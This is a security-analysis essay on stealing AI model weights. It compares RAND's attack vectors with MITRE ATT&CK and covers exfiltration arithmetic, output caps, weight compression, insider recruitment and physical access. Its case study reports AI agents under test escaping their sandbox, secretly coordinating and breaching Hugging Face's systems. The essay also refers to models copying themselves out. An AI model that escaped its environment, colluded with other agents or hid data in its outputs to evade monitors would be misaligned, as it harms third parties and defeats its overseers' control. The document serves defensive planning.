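Discovery, persistence and concealment may take up much of an intruder's time, but none of them has its own vector. A thief who has broken into a large company still has to find which of thousands of servers holds the weights. Persistence becomes important when the file takes a long time to copy. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them, so these groups are evidently good at both persistence and concealment. A security team that works only from the 38 vectors could forget to look for thieves who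 are already inside.

### The arithmetic of several steps

RAND scored each vector as one possible step towards the weights, but converting the feasibility scores into probabilities and multiplying them along a chain would give a meaningless result. This is partly because each score is a rounded summary of opinion, and multiplying several compounds the error.

Multiplying scores can also count the same difficulty twice, because a vector's score already allows for the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks the vector requires first. If a vector has a low score because its first step is hard, multiplying that score by the score for the first step lowers the result again for the same reason.

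The scores in one column may not describe the same attacker. Within each operational capacity class, RAND scored whichever attacker is best at each vector. In OC3, that could be a disgruntled employee for one vector and a crime syndicate for the next. Multiplying these scores would give the chances of a hypothetical attacker with both the employee's access and the syndicate's hackers.

Real probabilities would be more useful, but nobody has reliable ones for weight theft, so the numbers here are invented to show how the chances combine across a chain. Suppose a thief must get into the network, reach an account that can read the weights, and copy them out, and that these steps have independent chances of success of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. Adding the chances would give 120%, which is impossible.

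Now suppose the thief can try three independent ways of completing each step, once each, and each way succeeds with probability *p*. The thief fails at a step only if all three fail, so the chance of completing it is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Step | One way to do it | Three ways to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 87.5% |
| Reach an account that can read the weights | 40% | 78.4% |
| Copy the weights out | 30% | 65.7% |
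| **All three steps** | **6%** | **45%** |

The thief is more than seven times as likely to succeed, even though no single method has improved. Repeated operations have a similar effect. RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Ten independent operations, each with a 6% chance of success, would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same model shows what different defences would achieve against the thief with three ways to do each step:

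| Change | Thief's chance of success |
|---|---|
| No change | 45% |
| Block one of the three ways to copy the weights out | 35% |
| Block two of them | 21% |
| Add a fourth step, with three ways through at 30% each | 30% |
| Add a fourth step, with one way through at 30% | 14% |
| Catch the thief after 20% of failed attempts | 30% |
| Catch the thief after half of failed attempts | 16% |

Blocking the listed vectors one at a time can therefore reduce the risk of theft less than expected, because the thief can still use the others. Extra layers of defense help most when there are few ways through them. Detection is also more valuable than it looks from a list of vectors, because a thief who has to try several methods will fail more often, and each failure is a chance to catch them.

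These figures hold only if the steps are independent, which may not be true in a real company. If one stolen administrator account opens all three barriers, a thief with a 50% chance of stealing it has a 50% chance of getting the weights, so the three barriers protect no better than one. Dependence can also help the defender. If all three ways into the network rely on the same faulty program, one patch closes all of them.

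Defence in depth, using several layers so that one can fail without disaster, therefore requires layers that fail for different reasons. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes two independent security layers. It also strongly emphasises reducing the attack surface, meaning the software, accounts and connections that an attacker can reach. In the example, the second layer adds a step to the attack, and a smaller attack surface removes alternative routes. A company that only added the layer might leave attackers many ways round it.

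### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to its technical report, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other.

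METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scoring them. The attack was not an attempt to steal weights, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with the public models. But the breach offers a rare chance to compare a vector list with a kill chain using a well-documented intrusion at an AI company.

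As a list of RAND's vectors, it looks like this:

- individual zero-days
- using exposed credentials
- vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack
- expanding illegitimate access

As a chain, it looks like this:

| Stage | What the agents did | What they needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Reached the internet from OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw, starting on 8 July | Access to an internal service that supplied software packages |
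| Preparation | Found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public | Internet access |
| Entry | Used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed data for Hugging Face | An account that could upload data |
| Wider access | Gained greater control of the machine and collected credentials for cloud services and clusters | Code running on the machine |
| Movement | Entered several internal clusters over a weekend | The collected credentials |
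| Collection | Obtained internal data, including four private code repositories, by 13 July | Access to the internal systems |

The list is quicker to read and works well as a set of questions for another company, such as whether it has public credentials that still work or whether a dataset could run code on its servers. The chain shows where one answer affects another. For example, an exposed user account is more serious if it lets someone upload a file that Hugging Face's own machines will process.

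In the list, "Expanding illegitimate access" covers both gaining wider access on the first machine and moving from there into other clusters. The chain treats these as separate stages, and a defender could interrupt the intruders at either one. The agents controlled the machines they had taken over through a channel that kept moving between public services, but neither the four vectors nor the six stages include such a channel. The day-by-day summary in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) also lists persistence and cleanup on the last day. ATT&CK has tactics for all of these.

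The breach supports the idea that a defence at one stage can stop an attempt, but also shows that the protection may not last long. Agents in earlier tests had taken over the same package service, and OpenAI blocked the flaws they had used on 5 and 6 July. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within days agents found a different flaw and reached the internet.

Alternative paths mattered throughout the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but that together the actions gradually produced a way in. According to noze's figures, about 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. Hugging Face told Fortune that AI agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test" and replace failed paths faster.

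This is a problem for Hutchins and colleagues' argument about repetition, which assumes that intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down. If AI agents can cheaply write new tools and move to new servers, defenders will have fewer familiar signs to look for. The agents' many failures did leave evidence, but people would have struggled to read it all. Hugging Face used AI to pick out the signals that revealed the breach and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days.

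Reconstructing the chain was harder because it ran through two companies. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July described the malicious dataset and what followed, but the company did not yet know which model the agents used. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and told Hugging Face about the likely connection the next day. Hutchins and colleagues warn that a defender who can't reconstruct an early stage can't act on it next time, and Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to reconstruct that stage.

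A monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that it did not need to stop. On its own, a scan during a hacking test may well have looked harmless. A responder who treated it as a possible stage of an intrusion would have had more reason to ask what the agents could do with what they found.

### Attack trees and Attack Flow

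A developer can keep RAND's vectors and show how they combine by drawing an attack tree. The thief's goal, such as "obtain a complete copy of the weights", goes at the top, and the branches below each item show the steps or methods that would achieve it. An AND joins steps that the thief must all complete, and an OR joins alternatives. The invented example is a small attack tree, with one AND over three steps and an OR over three methods at each step.

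Attack trees show which steps different attacks share. If the same administrator account appears under six branches, protecting it blocks or weakens all six. Because a tree does not depend on network logs, a developer can draw it before any attack happens and can include bribery or a break-in alongside a software flaw.

The main drawback is the number of possible routes. Three steps with three methods each give 27 complete routes, and five steps with four methods each give 1,024. RAND's 38 vectors allow 50,616 sequences of three different vectors. Most would make no sense, but a person who knows the company's systems has to decide which ones do. A basic tree also doesn't show the order of the steps under an AND node, or an intruder repeating the same series of steps.

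Different people may also draw very different trees for the same system, because making one takes detailed knowledge and often relies on personal experience (Sonderen, 2019, *A Manual for Attack Trees*). A total probability calculated from such a tree would depend heavily on who drew it. Using the tree to look for shared steps is safer, especially if two teams draw their own and compare them.

Attack Flow, a project of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is better suited to recording intrusions that have already happened. Analysts use this format to draw diagrams that link actions, usually labelled with ATT&CK techniques, and can add the conditions the actions depend on and the assets they affect. Unlike a plain list of techniques, a flow of the Hugging Face breach could show that the collected credentials led to the internal clusters. Software can read the diagrams, so companies can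 exchange and compare them.

An analyst can draw the flow only after working out what happened, which for Hugging Face required records from two companies. The flow shows the route the intruders took, but not the others they could have taken. An analyst can add a box for an act outside ATT&CK, such as a bribe, but without a technique identifier, other companies' software has no standard way to match it with similar cases. Because there are few public cases of weight theft to draw, a developer would probably get more from a modest attack tree for each place it keeps the weights. It could still use Attack Flow to record its own incidents and staged attacks.

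## Exfiltration: moving terabytes out of a data centre

ATT&CK has a tactic, Exfiltration, for getting stolen data out, but RAND has no category for this step. RAND discusses it mainly under "nontrivial access to data or networks", because the methods in that category can carry data out of a system as well as let an attacker in. A security team could therefore work through all 38 of RAND's vectors without considering how a thief who had reached the weights would get a two-terabyte file out of the company.

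In August 2026, MITRE listed nine exfiltration techniques:

| Technique | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| T1041 Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | Sends the data through the channel they already use to control the victim's machines |
| T1048 Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol | Uses a different network protocol from that channel |
| T1011 Exfiltration Over Other Network Medium | Uses another kind of connection, such as Bluetooth |
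| T1052 Exfiltration Over Physical Medium | Carries the data out on a USB drive or other device |
| T1567 Exfiltration Over Web Service | Uploads the data to a legitimate service, such as cloud storage |
| T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account | Copies the data to their own account with the same cloud provider |
| T1020 Automated Exfiltration | Automates the transfer |
| T1029 Scheduled Transfer | Sends the data only at certain times |
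| T1030 Data Transfer Size Limits | Sends the data in small pieces |

The first six describe the route the data takes, and the other three describe how the attacker manages the transfer. Success does not depend on the total amount of data in any of the nine. If a spreadsheet and a complete model left by the same route, an analyst would give both thefts the same label.

T1030 comes closest, but it concerns the size of each piece. Among the examples in MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), the group APT28 split stolen files into chunks of less than a megabyte, and the malware Helminth sent up to 23 bytes at a time. Two terabytes would make at least two million chunks of the first size or 87 billion of the second. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (2025) recommends looking for packets of uniform size sent at regular intervals.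 Speed comes up only as something attackers choose. The malware StealBit, for instance, lets its user set a transfer rate that avoids detection.

This omission is probably reasonable for most of the thefts ATT&CK draws on, because passwords, emails and documents are small enough that an intruder who can send any data out can usually send everything they want.

### How long the transfer takes

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. Engineers usually measure files in bytes and network speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so ten megabytes a second is 80 times as fast as one megabit a second.

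| Amount of data | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte (a password file) | 8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte (a small database) | 2.2 hours | 100 seconds |
| 1 terabyte (a large model) | 93 days | 1.2 days |
| 2 terabytes | 185 days | 2.3 days |

Nobody could respond in time to the theft of the password file, but a theft that takes 93 days gives the security team three months to notice. If the thief needs the whole file, the team can still stop the theft by cutting the connection on day 92. Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

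The time needed to exfiltrate a model's weights depends on the combined speed of every route out of the building. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a two-terabyte model, that is 200 megabytes per server, which takes 27 minutes at one megabit a second.

### Capping the outgoing data

A developer can use this arithmetic for defence by limiting how fast data can leave the place where it keeps the weights. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for this. If the limit is low enough, an attacker can't get the weights out over the network even after taking over every server inside.

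The SL5 Standard requires such a cap. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights, and the systems that need to read them, in isolated "Weight Enclaves", and use hardware to limit the flow of data out of each one, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, whereas most other defences against exfiltration depend on detection. The draft doesn't specify the limit, which is to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attackers.

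Suppose a developer wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least two years. It would have to cap the enclave's outbound data at about 32 kilobytes a second. English text takes roughly six bytes a word, so the enclave could still send out about 5,000 words a second, which may be plenty for a research team but not for a service with millions of customers.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the defence assumes a model much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. They write mainly about models that a company uses internally for AI research, on a network with no outside connection. They also suggest saving bandwidth, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

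The assumption is much less reliable for a public service. Redwood Research estimates that the total output of a company's best model, over its lifetime, probably won't be more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model. But if the output is a thousand times larger, a thief needs only 0.1% of the traffic to take the whole model. The post gives about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to defeat a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful extra defence. These are guesses by a writer who claims no security expertise, and they depend on usage figures that AI companies keep private.

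RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output in its SL4 benchmark, although its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Both views could be right for different systems, since an internal research model and a popular chatbot send out very different amounts of data.

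At least one developer has started to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold a commercial model's weights. Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The controls rely partly on detecting unusual traffic and blocking it. Anthropic hopes to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to finish before being caught. To limit the flow, Anthropic first had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to other problems.

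If a developer can't tightly cap outgoing data, it can check that the model would have produced the answers being sent, which leaves less room for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for a service that sends out a terabyte a day, this check would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

### Compressing the weights before theft

A cap on outbound data based on the size of the original file is too loose if a thief can shrink the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) tests how much a thief could shrink a model. Companies compress models so that they run efficiently, which limits compression to about fourfold. A thief has to unpack the model only once, so they can accept a slow process that includes further training to repair the damage from compression.

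The best-supported result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The original scored 56.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%. After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and repair, it scored 54.9%. The study calls this 16-fold compression, though it is nearer 14-fold for weights stored at 16 bits each. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. At 0.58 bits per parameter, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4%.

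The seven-billion-parameter version did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter. The researchers gave this model only a twentieth as much repair training, so it is unclear how much of the loss a thief could recover with more.

The study also suggests that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, because the compressed weights stayed close to the originals on average. But nobody ran the full tests on the compressed model, and small errors in billions of weights could still make it much less capable. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier version of the work by Brown and Mazeika, also gives the 16-fold figure. That figure is the safer basis for planning, although frontier models are far larger than any model tested and may compress better.

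### What decides the theft time

To estimate the effect on a theft, the study imagines an attacker who has already taken over a server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the weights in ordinary answers sent to accounts they control. A partial copy is worth far less than a full one, and the attack fails if the defender detects it before the end. The time in days is

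T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the attack each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

The study assumes a model about the size of GPT-4 (3.6 terabytes), 200,000 accounts, hidden data in 10% of the output, 32-fold compression and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives:

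| What an average user receives each day | Time without compression | Time with compression | Chance of success without and with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2%, 83% |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89%, 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4%, over 99.9% |

Compression makes the theft 32 times faster in every row, but adding one image a day makes it 51 times faster. The kind of output a service sends can therefore matter more than how well the thief compresses the model. The study suggests physically separating the servers that hold a language model from those that produce images and audio, and limiting the data that passes between them.

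The chance of detection matters just as much. At 0.1% a day, compression barely affects the chances of the attacker in the second row, who would probably have succeeded anyway. At 1% a day, compression would raise that attacker's chance of success from 31% to 96%, while the attacker in the first row would have only a 15% chance of success even with compression.

The number of accounts is the assumption most favourable to the attacker. The study takes 200,000 as the most that could go unnoticed among 100 million daily users. With 2,000 accounts, exfiltration would take about a year instead of 3.7 days. The study acknowledges that its model ignores how heavier activity might make an attacker easier to detect, and collecting hidden data through 200,000 accounts would involve a great deal of activity. The drop from months to days is therefore plausible for an attacker who can work at that scale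 undetected, but a smaller operation would take much longer.

The researchers tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training made compression only 3–10% more costly.
- **Changing the weights regularly.** The model behaves the same after each change, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer of a small model. Recovering a whole model was much harder.
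- **Adding a watermark.** A hidden 128-bit label can record which server a copy came from and when. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

The study favours the watermark because it is cheap and effective. The watermark doesn't prevent theft, though, so it is mainly useful for finding out how a theft happened.

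Compression also weakens the cap in the earlier example. If a thief can shrink the two-terabyte model 32-fold, moving it out takes 23 days instead of two years. To make it take two years again, the developer would have to lower the cap to about one kilobyte (roughly 165 words) a second.

But the developer can compress too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. That would let roughly 5,000 words' worth of answers a second through the lower cap, which almost exactly offsets the thief's compression. In their more extreme method, a weak model outside the enclave puts ten yes-or-no questions to a strong model inside it, so only ten bits have to leave. On maths word problems that only the stronger models had solved, the weak model got 23% right with this method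 and 19% when it answered its own questions, so the strong model contributed little.

### Stealing the key or the drive

A side channel too slow to carry the weights could still leak a decryption key, because the key is so much smaller. A common key length is 256 bits, which would take just over four minutes to send at one bit a second. A terabyte would take more than 250,000 years at that speed.

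The key is useful only to someone who can also get the encrypted weights. If the only copy is inside the enclave, the thief still has to move it past the cap. If there is an encrypted backup in ordinary cloud storage, the thief may be able to download it at full speed, since the enclave's cap doesn't apply there. The SL5 Standard's rule about large transfers makes the keys more valuable because it creates encrypted copies outside the enclave, on drives in transit. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware-protected storage for keys, including a secure component in each AI chip that the host computer cannot read.

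Carrying the weights out on a physical drive avoids the cap. Someone who carries a two-terabyte drive out of a building in ten minutes has moved data at an average of 27 gigabits a second. If the drive already holds the weights, they don't need to copy them first. ATT&CK covers this under T1052, and RAND reports that USB drives are the typical way of getting data out of networks with no outside connection. The compression study excludes this case by assuming that the attacker isn't on site, and Redwood Research makes a similar exception for a thief with a thumb drive.

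Defending against physical theft means controlling what people carry out. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for rules that would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room, and Redwood Research suggests a single entrance where guards search everyone who leaves. Encryption also helps, because a stolen drive is useless without the key. The developer should avoid giving any one employee access to both the drives and the key.

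## Bribery, coercion and planted employees

An employee who can open the weight files has already passed most of the barriers an intruder would have to break through. A thief can pay or threaten such an employee, get an accomplice hired, or put pressure on the company itself. RAND's human intelligence category has five vectors of this kind. ATT&CK fully matches none of them, although it fully matches 11 of the 15 vectors in the first four categories.

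### The five human vectors

The vectors differ mainly in who helps the thief and why. The examples come from RAND.

| Vector | Who helps, and why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | An employee, for money, as a favour or out of conviction | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited inside US intelligence because of her views on American policy in Central America |
| Extortion | An employee, under threat of harm to themselves or their family | Ukrainian intelligence officers whom Russia allegedly forced to spy by threatening to kill their families |
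| Candidate placement | An accomplice who was working for the attacker before joining the company | Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union |
| Organizational leverage | The company, under financial or legal pressure, perhaps without realising it | Huawei, which the US Department of Justice accused of using ordinary business with American companies to steal trade secrets |
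| Organizationally approved access | Some or all of the company's leaders, knowingly and perhaps for payment | Carnivore, the FBI's court-approved wiretap |

Bribery, coercion and planted employees call for different defences. Screening applicants may catch a planted candidate, but not an employee who gets into debt five years later. Limiting what one person can copy helps in both cases, but does little if the chief executive has approved the access.

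Cooperation can turn into extortion. RAND describes recruiters who persuade someone to do a small favour, such as copying a single file, and then threaten to report them unless they keep helping. Placement can also be hard to tell from later recruitment. One of RAND's placement examples is a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China, but the accusation alone doesn't show whether anyone had recruited her before she applied.

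The 2026 list for research ideas drops approved access and adds seduction, former employees and elicitation (drawing out secrets in conversation). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are particularly vulnerable to elicitation because they are used to discussing technical work openly at conferences.

These additions matter less for weights, which are too large to memorise, but an employee might still reveal where the company keeps its backups, or which colleagues have access and are unhappy at work. Seduction can lead to lasting access to an employee and their devices. It also has its own defence, because the benchmark for the 2026 report's fourth security level requires staff to report certain relationships. This is a better reason to list seduction separately from bribery than the difference in motive.

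### A recruiter can pose as anyone

RAND points out that foreign agents can avoid being refused or reported by lying to the employees they recruit about who they are and what they want. Most employees would refuse an open request to betray their company for a foreign government, and some would report the agent.

A recruiter can also fit the story to the employee's beliefs. The recruiter might tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that a copy of the files will make it more transparent, or tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down. Other employees may never learn that they are doing anything wrong, because the recruiter says they are being paid to try out a new product.

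Loyalty therefore protects less than it seems to, because the employee may believe they are serving the company or the public. Reporting also protects less, because an employee who reports the approach can describe only the recruiter's false identity, so the recruiter can try again with somebody else.

Training that warns staff only about spies offering cash would miss most of this. A simpler rule is that nobody may copy weights for an outsider, whatever the reason. Employees with real concerns also need a legitimate way to report them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected whistleblower reporting from their second security level upwards. Such reporting may leave recruiters fewer frustrated employees to approach, although there is little evidence on how much it helps.

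### The five vectors in ATT&CK

By the rules used for the earlier categories, three of the five vectors match ATT&CK partially and two have no match.

| Vector | Match | Closest ATT&CK entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Partial | T1586 Compromise Accounts; T1204 User Execution | Paying or persuading an employee to copy the files themselves |
| Extortion | Partial | T1684 Social Engineering | Threats of violence, and threats against relatives |
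| Candidate placement | Partial | T1684 Social Engineering | Training an agent and getting them hired |
| Organizational leverage | None | – | – |
| Organizationally approved access | None | – | – |

ATT&CK has no separate entry for bribery, but its *Compromise Accounts* technique mentions paying employees, suppliers or business partners for access to credentials. This covers an engineer who sells a password, but not one who sells a model checkpoint directly.

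The matches for extortion and placement are weaker. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) includes threatening people with repercussions if they don't comply, mainly to make them act quickly. It also lists recruiting among the business processes that attackers use to make malicious requests look normal. A fake applicant does something similar, but a stricter reader could reasonably say that placement has no match.

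Whether ATT&CK covers organizational leverage is also a close call. RAND's example is an investor who promotes a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. If a thief then got in through that institution's connection, an analyst could use Trusted Relationship (T1199). But that technique describes a later step, and ATT&CK has no technique for the investor's pressure. For the same reason, Valid Accounts (T1078) never counts as a match, since nearly every insider logs in at some point, whoever recruited them.

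These gaps follow from ATT&CK's focus on computer systems, where the same recruitment can lead to several different acts. MITRE's *LAPSUS$* (2022), as it stood in March 2026, lists the extortion group's payments to employees for credentials under Compromise Accounts and its use of those credentials under Valid Accounts. It lists the group's recruitment of employees who approved a login request or installed remote-control software under User Execution. No identifier marks all the cases of insider recruitment, so anyone who wanted to know how often it happens would have to read the descriptions.

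MITRE's advice on detecting Social Engineering has the same focus. It suggests looking for sensitive actions soon after a message or call, such as a password reset, a change of role or a script copied from a chat. An engineer who meets a recruiter in person and opens a checkpoint as usual the following week would show none of these signs.

### Fake recruiters and fake applicants

ATT&CK's coverage of North Korean job fraud is mostly about fake recruiters rather than fake applicants. MITRE's *Contagious Interview* (2025) describes a group that poses as recruiters, interviews software developers and gets them to run malware disguised as a coding test. In version 20 of ATT&CK, MITRE lists four procedures under Impersonation that involve fake recruiters or job offers, and none that involves a fake applicant.

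Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes this campaign from Wagemole, in which North Korean IT workers use stolen identities to apply for remote jobs. Unit 42 has twice found connections between the two campaigns, but they call for different defences. A company can protect its staff from fake recruiters partly by blocking unknown programs on their laptops, whereas a fake applicant who gets the job receives a laptop from the company.

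The second scheme is large. Nisos' *DPRK employment fraud operation* describes one cell of up to 22 operatives who sent at least 166,893 applications in about nine months and received at least 76 offers, about one for every 2,200 applications. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes another cluster that applied to more than 1,100 companies, many of them in software and technology. Its operators used AI-generated profile photos and customised ChatGPT assistants.

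RAND considered candidate placement costly because the attacker has to train an agent for a sensitive role. Remote hiring has made a crude version of it much cheaper. But the cell that Nisos studied avoided security jobs that might expose it, and it mainly wanted wages, which gave its workers a reason not to risk their salaries by stealing anything.

That could change once the worker is inside. Sophos' *Nickel Tapestry expands fraudulent worker operations* reports that some of these workers may take data within days of starting and use it for coercion only after they leave, and that other North Korean groups could use the workers' access. The application figures therefore show that fake candidates can get hired at many companies, but they are little help in estimating how many could reach a frontier model's weights.

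### MITRE's insider-threat knowledge base

MITRE covers insiders in a separate catalogue, the Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense started it because people who investigate insiders had no common language for sharing what they had seen without identifying the company or person involved. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes the catalogue as evidence-based and drawn from contributors in several sectors.

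The knowledge base lists techniques that insiders have used on company systems, with ways to detect and prevent them. The center has also added "Observable Human Indicators", which are objective attributes of the insiders in its cases. These include some information about the person that logs can't capture.

It still doesn't replace RAND's human vectors, because it starts from what an insider does at work, while RAND's vectors start from how an outsider gains the insider's help. Its evidence also depends on companies noticing an insider and agreeing to share the case. It therefore leaves out spies nobody has caught, and unpublished attacks are probably at least as big a problem here as in ATT&CK.

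For 2026, the center planned to study when ordinary acts, such as compressing files into a zip archive, point to a malicious insider. This study could be useful to AI developers, whose researchers copy and compress large files all the time. The center also planned to publish advice on the technology, policies and governance that an insider-threat programme needs. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct form of insider threat.

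### Three insiders

None of the following cases was a theft of model weights, but each involved someone with legitimate access.

In 2024, the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a fake North Korean IT worker. IT Brew's *Fake IT workers no longer just a scheme used by North Korean* (2024) reported that the job was on KnowBe4's internal AI team. KnowBe4 said the new employee's laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived, but its security team noticed and it lost no data. According to ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*, new staff at KnowBe4 start in a highly restricted area with no access to production systems.

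The KnowBe4 case fits easily under candidate placement in RAND's list. ATT&CK has techniques for the malware that led KnowBe4 to the worker. But a more patient worker, who installed nothing and did the job well for a year, would have left the security team much less to find. The restricted area would have limited the harm only until the company trusted them with more access.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customer data. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account histories, but no passwords or private keys. The criminals then demanded $20 million, which Coinbase refused to pay.

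This case falls under bribes and cooperation on RAND's list. The ransom demand doesn't make it extortion too, because RAND's extortion vector means threatening a person to get access, and these criminals already had the data. ATT&CK's wording about paying for credentials doesn't quite fit, since the support staff used their own access, so an analyst could use ATT&CK to record the copying but not the bribe.

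In earlier months, Coinbase had dismissed some of these employees after its monitoring showed them opening records they had no business reason to see. Its systems had not recorded what connected the incidents, and it concluded that they belonged to one campaign only after the ransom demand. A company that routinely asked whether someone had paid a dismissed employee might have made the connection sooner.

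The third case is the closest to AI weight theft. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working on AI ventures in China. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

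ATT&CK covers the technical part of this case well. Ding used a valid account and moved the files to cloud storage, and ATT&CK has a technique for each. To avoid detection, Ding first pasted material into a notes application and converted the notes to PDFs, so a system that checked only for copies of the original files could have missed the PDFs.

RAND's five vectors fit Ding's case poorly, because all of them describe an adversary who gets help from inside, while Ding stood to benefit personally. "Bribes and cooperation" includes employees who have their own agenda, but only when they cooperate with somebody else. RAND does include insiders in its OC3 class, so its security levels allow for this threat even though no vector describes it exactly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the indictment, without naming Ding, as an example of the risk from former employees. That doesn't quite fit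 either, because the uploads came before Ding left, and a developer that relied on its exit procedures would have acted too late.

### Does recruitment belong in a security taxonomy?

There is a reasonable case for leaving recruitment out. Security teams watch computers, but recruitment happens in bars, at conferences and on personal phones, so an entry for it would give them nothing to look for. An analyst responding to an alert would have to guess between "bribed" and "extorted", which would make the company's records less reliable.

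ATT&CK already includes some attack preparations that the victim can't see. For example, it has a technique for buying stolen data, which LAPSUS$ did on criminal forums. An entry for recruiting insiders could likewise help defenders understand how an attack began.

A team can also reduce the harm from recruitment without detecting it. Suppose a recruiter can approach everyone with access to the weights, and each person independently has a 1% chance of agreeing to help. The table compares a company where one person can copy the weights with one where any two people must act together.

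| People with access | Chance that at least one agrees | Chance that at least two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

The table shows why the number of people with access matters so much, and why a two-person rule works best when that number is small, although a real recruiter could not approach 200 people without raising suspicion, and friends who share a grievance may not decide independently. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and deeper background checks for staff with more access. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop top state operations, or would need the government's help.

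A planner who saw only "Valid Accounts" could easily miss these measures, because the obvious response to a misused account is stronger login checks, which a bribed engineer would pass.

The objection is stronger for incident records. When an alert is raised, the analyst usually knows only that an account opened a file, and should record only that. The reason may come out months later, through an interview, a ransom demand or a court case. A developer can therefore plan with RAND's human vectors, label events with ATT&CK, and keep a separate field for how the insider became involved, left blank until that is known.

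## Physical access, emanations and tampered equipment

A thief without an accomplice inside the company can walk into the building, pick up signals that leak out of it, or tamper with a server before it arrives. RAND lists 13 vectors for these methods in three categories: nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorized physical access, and supply chain attacks. The table compares them with version 20 of ATT&CK under the same rules as before.

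| Category | Vector | Match | Closest ATT&CK entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontrivial access | Digital access to air-gapped networks | Full | T1091 Replication Through Removable Media; T1092 Communication Through Removable Media; T1052 Exfiltration Over Physical Medium | Unusual channels, such as sound |
| | Side channels | None | – | – |
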